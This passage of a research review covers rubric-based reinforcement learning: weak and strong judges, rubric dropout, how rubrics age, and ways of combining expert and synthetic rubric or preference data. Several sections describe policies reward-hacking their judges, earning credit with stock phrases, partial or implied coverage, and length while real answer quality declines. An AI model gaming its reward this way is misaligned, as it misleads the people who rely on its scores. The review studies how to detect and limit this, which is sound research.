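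The effect on appropriateness varies by subject and judge. On a separate set of general criteria, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. For the medical policy, a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a 17.7-point gain in coverage and an 8.2-point loss in appropriateness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a 5.5-point gain and a 28.1-point loss. No physician reviewed the trained policy's answers, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

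Hou and colleagues' results also suggest that the harm is not inevitable. After similar training on RubricHub, their Qwen3-4B improved from 64.8 to 68.4 on MedQA, a medical exam with known answers, whereas the policy trained with the weighted sum in the other study fell from 65.2 to 62.6. Part of the difference may come from the judge used during training, which was GPT-OSS-120B in Hou and colleagues' study and a small ByteDance model in the other.

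### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the judge's mistakes from the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judge's verdicts. At each checkpoint, the team calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three checkers rejected.

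With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or covered a related topic instead of the specific point. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

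A better judge solved only part of the problem. On the medical prompts, the three leading models preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what rubrics leave out. In the RubricHub rubrics they examined, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, have a smaller imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on rewarding content and 22.5% on checking for errors or unwanted material.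 Having experts write the rubrics may therefore reduce the problem, but it probably does not remove it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead, but one of its experiments supports both explanations. The experiment added a criterion to every rubric requiring the answer to stay on the question and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Filling a gap in the rubric and changing how the criteria combine each raised the score, and doing both raised it most. But the added criterion closely resembles what the test measures, so these gains may not extend to other faults.

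#### Detecting the turning point

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and, every 20 steps, had two judges score its answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult prompts. The score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, climbed to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of its scores by the same amount, so it can't explain why the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions.

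Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all answers in a group so that their rewards remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores changed much less, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropping any criteria.

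Finding that moment normally takes a stronger judge, which in this study cost twenty times as much per token as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They show the policy the rubric, let it write an answer, and measure how much less likely the same answer would be without the rubric. In their runs, this gap stopped narrowing at about the same time as the leading models' scores stopped rising. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build known biases into a judge so that researchers can see exactly when a policy begins to exploit them. They also test an agent that looks for this point in training logs.

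Scale AI employs most of the researchers on *Rubric Dropout* and all of those on the paper by Mahmoud and colleagues. Neither study directly promotes the company's annotation business, because both trained only on model-written rubrics. None of these experiments compared a policy trained on expert rubrics with one trained on synthetic rubrics, so they don't show which kind is harder to exploit.

### How rubrics age

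A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot help a test rank models or help GRPO tell answers apart. If a policy meets a criterion 95% of the time and its answers are independent, all sixteen answers in a group will meet it in 44% of groups (0.95¹⁶). If the policy meets it 99% of the time, the figure rises to 85%.

A rubric set can quickly stop being useful for training. In *Rubric Dropout*, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reward on the medical rubrics it was trained on averaged 98.0% between steps 400 and 600, after at most about 1.3 passes through the data. The policy had almost no room left to improve on those rubrics, at least as the training judge applied them, although the stronger judge gave it only 28.2% on HealthBench-Hard.

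Rubrics also become outdated because models develop new faults. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work which found that rubrics written before training can miss problems that appear only as the policy changes. For example, a rubric writer who has seen only short answers has little reason to include a criterion against a 10,000-character reply.

*Rubricon* tries to anticipate this by giving its rubrics "headroom", meaning criteria that stronger future models will still sometimes fail. When it borrows criteria from rejected drafts, it ignores any that every example answer passes. The researchers tested the finished rubrics on answers from several models newer than the rubric-writing model, but say it is unclear how long the rubrics will remain useful as models improve.

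Developers therefore have to renew expert-written rubric sets, and pay for the writing again, whether they use them for training or testing. When they renew a test, they must also rescore older models, because results on the old and new criteria are not comparable. A developer could get more from each set by keeping it private as a test until the leading models meet most of its criteria, then releasing it as training data for smaller models that still fail many of them.

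## Using a little expert work to guide much synthetic data

Developers can combine expert and synthetic data by using a small amount of human work to correct the process that generates the synthetic data. In the clearest test so far, reward models trained on pairs from the same pool averaged 83.0 when human labels guided the selection and 74.5 when models selected the pairs alone. However, those labels came from annotators who compared answers, and there is less evidence about experts who supply or correct rubrics.

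### Pooling and correcting

Banerjee and colleagues split a fixed budget between human and synthetic preference pairs, and no mixture beat the better single source on average. They pooled the two kinds of pair, which leaves the errors in the synthetic ones uncorrected, so the result is not a strong objection to every hybrid.

The way expert labels are used matters, as the earlier made-up example of shared bias shows. In that example, only the synthetic labels are biased, and every label has a variance v of 1. Splitting $200 equally buys 76 expert labels and 10,000 synthetic ones. Averaging them all gives an expected squared error of about 0.010, the same as using the synthetic labels alone, because synthetic labels make up 99% of the pool.

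Alternatively, the developer can have the model label the 76 expert examples too, average the differences between its labels and the experts', and subtract that average from the synthetic estimate. If the differences have variance v_d, with n synthetic labels and m examples labelled by both, then

expected squared error = v/n + v_d/m.

The bias is gone. With v_d at 0.2, the error is 0.0027, compared with 0.0065 for spending the whole $200 on experts. The method beats buying expert labels alone only if the model's labels follow the experts' closely enough to keep v_d below about 0.49.

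The better pipelines also use human work to find where a model's judgement is wrong and correct it there, though real pipelines do not do this by subtracting a number.

### Human labels that steer the judges

The largest example is SynPref-40M, a set of 40 million preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered from more than 40 public sources in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Models wrote the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs. The team kept 26 million pairs and used them to train eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

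In the early stage, a language model first labels each pair with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, which qualities the user wants, and a guideline for judging that pair. The guideline is close to a short synthetic rubric. People who checked 500 of them rated them 4.03 out of 5 on average.

Annotators then follow a strict protocol to decide which answer is better. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They may consult language models but may not let one make the decision. The pairs they label form the gold set, and the pairs labeled by model judges form the silver set.

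The team repeated the following steps eight times:

1. Train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
3. Have several model judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each judge votes more than once, and the team combines the results.

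The number of new pairs retrieved for each gold pair depends on p, the probability the reward model assigns to the human verdict. The number is 8 if p is 0.5 or lower. Otherwise it is 8(1 − p), rounded up, so p = 0.6 brings in four new pairs and p = 0.95 brings in one. Most of the new labels therefore go to the kinds of pair the reward model handles badly.

This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the team processed the remaining tens of millions without further human labels. Where the best reward model so far disagreed with a pair's existing label, the judges labelled the pair again, still with human-labelled examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model on the gold set alone, and kept pairs whose existing label agreed with this model and with either the judges or the best reward model.

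People checked samples of the filter's output and agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71% and 60%.

Liu and colleagues say humans checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2% of the pairs kept. The actual number was probably much lower, because fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 in total. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, that many labels would cost $8,000 to $82,000.

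One of the eight models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model also raised the score of a version of Llama-3.1-8B from 33.2 to 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, whereas training with the better of two older Skywork models raised it to 34.4.

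### Separating human guidance from size

To check whether a set of 26 million pairs might do well because of its size alone, the Skywork team refiltered the pairs gathered in each round using only the judges and the best reward model. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on each version. "Reversed" means the team also swapped the labels of pairs the filter had rejected and added them back.

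| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

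After eight rounds, human guidance added 4.8 points without the reversed pairs and 8.5 with them. Adding the reversed pairs gained 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. The unguided filter evidently rejected many correctly labeled pairs, so reversing the pairs it rejected did as much harm as good.

The gap may understate the value of the human labels, because the team had already used them to help choose which pairs entered the pool. But the comparison covers only the first stage, and the team did not test the second stage, which supplied most of the data, without human guidance.

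More data helped once the labels were sound. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting set brought no improvement, but adding filtered pairs kept raising scores, with the largest gains in the second stage. Even so, 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the previous best. Premise 4 is therefore partly right for reward models fitted to preference pairs. Large numbers of pairs are useful, but only a small fraction of them need human attention.

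Annotators also helped more when they checked the answers carefully with good tools. In a separate experiment, annotators who saw just the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average score only from 71.0 to 71.4. With the model's notes they raised it to 72.1, and with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models, they raised it to 74.2.

These people were trained annotators and some of the researchers, not specialists. The team reports that some pairs were hard for non-specialists to judge, and that models with search tools were the only affordable option for those pairs. Annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The method has therefore been shown to work on preferences that a careful layperson can verify. It may work as well when the gold labels require a cardiologist, but such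 labels would cost far more than 70 cents.

### Expert rubrics as examples for a rubric writer

Existing expert rubrics can guide a model in a similar way. *RubricRAG* compares five ways of getting Qwen3-14B to write rubrics for HealthBench questions. In three of them, the model received the question alone, the question with 20 randomly chosen rubrics written by physicians, or the question with the rubrics for the 20 most similar questions. The other two trained the model, either to reproduce physicians' rubrics directly or with reinforcement learning that rewarded similarity to them.

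The table reports similarity and score correlation. For similarity, a judge rates how closely each generated criterion matches its nearest counterpart in the expert rubric, and vice versa. The score combines both sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. For score correlation, a small judge model grades one physician-written answer to each of 300 questions twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' own. The measure is Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores.

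| How the model wrote its rubrics | Similarity, HealthBench | Similarity, ResearchRubrics | Score correlation, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.521 | 0.514 | 0.426 |
| With random expert rubrics as examples | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.466 |
| With expert rubrics for similar questions | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.545 |
| After supervised training | 0.481 | – | 0.457 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.551 | – | 0.331 |

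Retrieving similar examples came closest to the experts on every measure, without any training, but its correlation of 0.545 is only moderate. It is also not comparable to Rubricon's 0.43, because RubricRAG measures the correlation of scores across different questions. Rubricon measures how rubrics rank eight answers to the same prompt, which is the kind of ranking reinforcement learning depends on.

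Reinforcement learning gave the second-highest similarity on HealthBench but the lowest correlation. A rubric can apparently resemble an expert's and still produce quite different scores, so it is risky to train a rubric writer to maximize similarity.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote ten sensible-sounding criteria, but it gave negative points to five that describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, so a perfect answer would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a total of zero. An answer that met the five positive criteria and did everything the rubric meant to forbid would get full marks.

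This mistake may be common, since the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written from the question alone and 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. Random examples raised the first average to 0.397, so the model seems to have learned from them how to use the points. Examples from similar questions also improved the rubrics' content. For the woman in labour, they led to criteria about arranging transport and monitoring the mother and baby until the transport arrived.

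Even with retrieval, the improved rubric had one reversed penalty, worth 10 points, and several overlapping criteria. Across the test set, the share of physicians' criteria with no close match fell from 56% to 41%, but the share of pairs of generated criteria that were near-duplicates rose from about 13% to 17%.

The pool of expert rubrics can be small. For ResearchRubrics, the model could draw on only 100 other prompts and saw five examples at a time, yet using similar examples instead of random ones raised similarity by 0.075. But those hundred rubrics took about 2,800 hours to produce, so the approach saves work by reusing them many times. A developer whose prompts differ greatly from those experts have covered would gain less. *RubricRAG* also does not test whether any of its rubrics produce a better policy.

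### Physicians who correct samples

Experts can also correct what a model has written. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), who work for the medical AI developer Xunfei Healthcare, used this approach to build a set of about 50,000 examples. They selected 51,990 medical questions from nine public datasets and had three leading models answer them. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote the rubrics, following general instructions from experts.

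Physicians reviewed the rubrics in batches of 500 and corrected false statements and omissions. The corrected rubrics went back into Gemini's prompt as examples for the next round, so each correction could influence thousands of later rubrics. By the end, 96.4% of the generated rubrics passed the experts' review. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 1,900 rubrics would still fail. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against the criteria and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time.

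Small samples can be enough because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Before the experts corrected GPT-4.1's verdicts, four causes accounted for 69% of its errors:

- loose criteria for medical risk (23%)
- unclear standards for an answer's opening sentence (19%)
- misread medical definitions (17%)
- inconsistent treatment of disclaimers (10%)

A single change to the instructions could remove many errors of one kind. If a fault affects a share q of all rubrics, a random sample of m contains at least one example with probability

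1 − (1 − q)^m.

A batch of 500 rubrics is almost certain to include a fault that affects 2% of rubrics, but has only a 39% chance of including one that affects 0.1%, or about 50 rubrics in this set. Rare but dangerous errors therefore need a targeted search as well as random checks. An expert also has to notice the fault, which is harder when the problem is a missing criterion.

*RUBAS* relied on a smaller check, comparing model-written rubrics with human-revised ones on 200 cases. A sample of that size has a 98% chance of including a fault that affects 2% of cases, but only an 18% chance of including one that affects 0.1%. Comparing a draft with its own revision can also overstate the quality of the model's rubrics, since a reviser who starts from the draft may leave much of it in place.

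#### A rule that applies to every rubric

Experts can influence the whole set through the scoring rule too. Geng and colleagues divide each rubric into ordinary criteria, bonus criteria for excellent answers, and safety criteria. If S₁ is the weighted share of ordinary criteria met, S₂ the number of bonus criteria met and S₃ the number of safety violations, then

reward = min(S₁ + αS₂, 1 + β) − λS₃,

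where α sets the size of the bonus, β limits how far it can lift the reward above 1, and λ is at least 1 + β. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1.2, an answer that meets every other criterion but breaks one safety rule gets at most 0. A safe answer that meets 80% of the ordinary criteria gets 0.8. A long answer therefore cannot make up for a dangerous recommendation by collecting easy points, as it can under a plain weighted sum.

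Qwen3-8B scored 81.5% on safety when the team trained it with a single combined score, compared with 90.3% when the reward kept safety separate. Its scores on ordinary criteria were almost the same (91.2% and 90.9%). The rule costs nothing per example, so an expert's improvement to it applies to all 50,000 examples at no extra cost.

#### Evidence for the physicians' contribution

Geng and colleagues also compared their ProMedical rubrics with those from other methods. They relabelled an existing medical preference dataset with each set of rubrics and trained Qwen3-8B on the result. When each criterion served as a separate training example, accuracy was 81.3% with the method of Gunjal and colleagues, 81.6% with InfiMed-ORBIT, and 83.6% with ProMedical. Letting the rubric writer consult medical literature raised ProMedical's accuracy to 84.3%.

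The methods also differ in their instructions and in how they structure a rubric, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the physicians' corrections. It also does not cleanly separate expert from synthetic data, because InfiMed-ORBIT draws on physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. The extra 0.7 points from medical literature suggest that published sources can supply some of the knowledge a rubric writer lacks.

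The results look better on ProMedical's own benchmark, where its 8-billion-parameter reward model ranks the answers correctly in 86.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5. Licensed physicians supplied the verdicts, but the benchmark's rubrics come from the same pipeline as the training data. The paper also gives two different safety scores for the reward model. The results table lists 87.39%, compared with 77.39% for GPT-5, but the discussion gives the reward model 77.39% as well.

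### Expert writing instead of expert rubrics

Experts produce far more reports, advice and solutions than rubrics, and some training methods can learn directly from such work. Gunjal and colleagues had models turn reference answers into rubrics. *RL-XAR* (October 2026) learns rubrics that distinguish expert writing from the policy's own, and repeats this as the policy improves.

Suppose that experienced lawyers' letters state the deadline for a reply in the first paragraph, while the policy's letters state it near the end. "States the deadline in the first paragraph" becomes a criterion because it separates the two kinds of letter. Once the policy has learned to do this, the criterion no longer separates them, and the next round needs a criterion based on another difference. This addresses the problem of rubrics becoming too easy during training, without anyone having to write new criteria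 by hand.

However, the method can pick up habits that have nothing to do with quality, such as frequent use of abbreviations in the lawyers' letters. Rubricon's comparison of a strong and a weak model carries the same risk. Experts could catch such habits by reviewing the learned criteria, which would take less time than writing the rubrics.

The approach also assumes that the experts write better than the policy, which is doubtful for some kinds of text. The physicians' answers in HealthBench, for instance, score poorly under the physicians' own rubrics. If a policy already covers more of the important points than the expert texts do, training it to resemble them could make it worse on those points. Expert writing is a safer guide when the experts had time to work carefully, as in a finished legal opinion, than when they wrote a quick reply for a dataset.

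*Online Rubrics Elicitation* (2025) also adds criteria during training, but derives them by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy. It can therefore respond to a fault that appears only after training has begun, such as growing length, even if no expert text exists for the prompt. If both sets of answers omit the same point, comparing them will not reveal the omission, but comparing them with expert writing can, provided the expert included that point. A developer could use both methods, the first to find new faults and the second to add expert knowledge missing from the models' answers.

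### What an equal-cost comparison would need

None of the experiments on SynPref-40M, RubricRAG or ProMedical compares human-guided data with purely synthetic data at equal cost. The Skywork comparison comes closest because both versions start from the same pool, but the guided version also used the annotators' work.

Liu and colleagues do provide a way to calculate the cost. If c_H, c_J and c_A are the prices of a human label, a guided judge's label and an automatically filtered pair, then

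total cost = c_H × (human labels) + c_J × (judge labels) + c_A × (filtered pairs).

They illustrate this with a budget of $50,000 and prices of $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per judge label and $0.01 per filtered pair. Their suggested plan exceeds the budget, because its 50,000 human labels and 500,000 judge labels already cost $50,000, and it also includes several million filtered pairs. A plan with 50,000 human labels, 250,000 judge labels and 1.25 million filtered pairs would fit.

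At the same prices, 100,000 human labels cost as much as a million labels from judges. Buying the extra judge labels would probably not have closed the gap in the Skywork experiment, because the version filtered by models alone gained only 1.7 points between the second round and the eighth. Better judges might have closed it. A panel of all the models used as judges, including some added late in the project, averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, slightly above the 85.8 of the reward model it had helped to train. An unguided pipeline that used the strongest judges from the start could therefore do better than the one in the experiment, and human guidance might add less to it.

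Expert correction of rubrics can cost very little per example. At the $5 estimated earlier for a three-minute expert review, a batch of 500 rubrics costs $2,500. Spread over ProMedical's 51,990 questions, that is about five cents per rubric, and ten such batches would come to about 48 cents per rubric. Geng and colleagues compare their pipeline's token use with that of two other methods, but token counts don't include the physicians' time.

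A fair test could have two developers produce rubrics for the same 50,000 questions. One would spend $25,000 on ten batches of corrections, and the other would spend the same amount on more drafts, stronger models and more checking by judges. Each would then train a copy of the same policy with its rubrics, and physicians who had worked on neither set would compare the answers.
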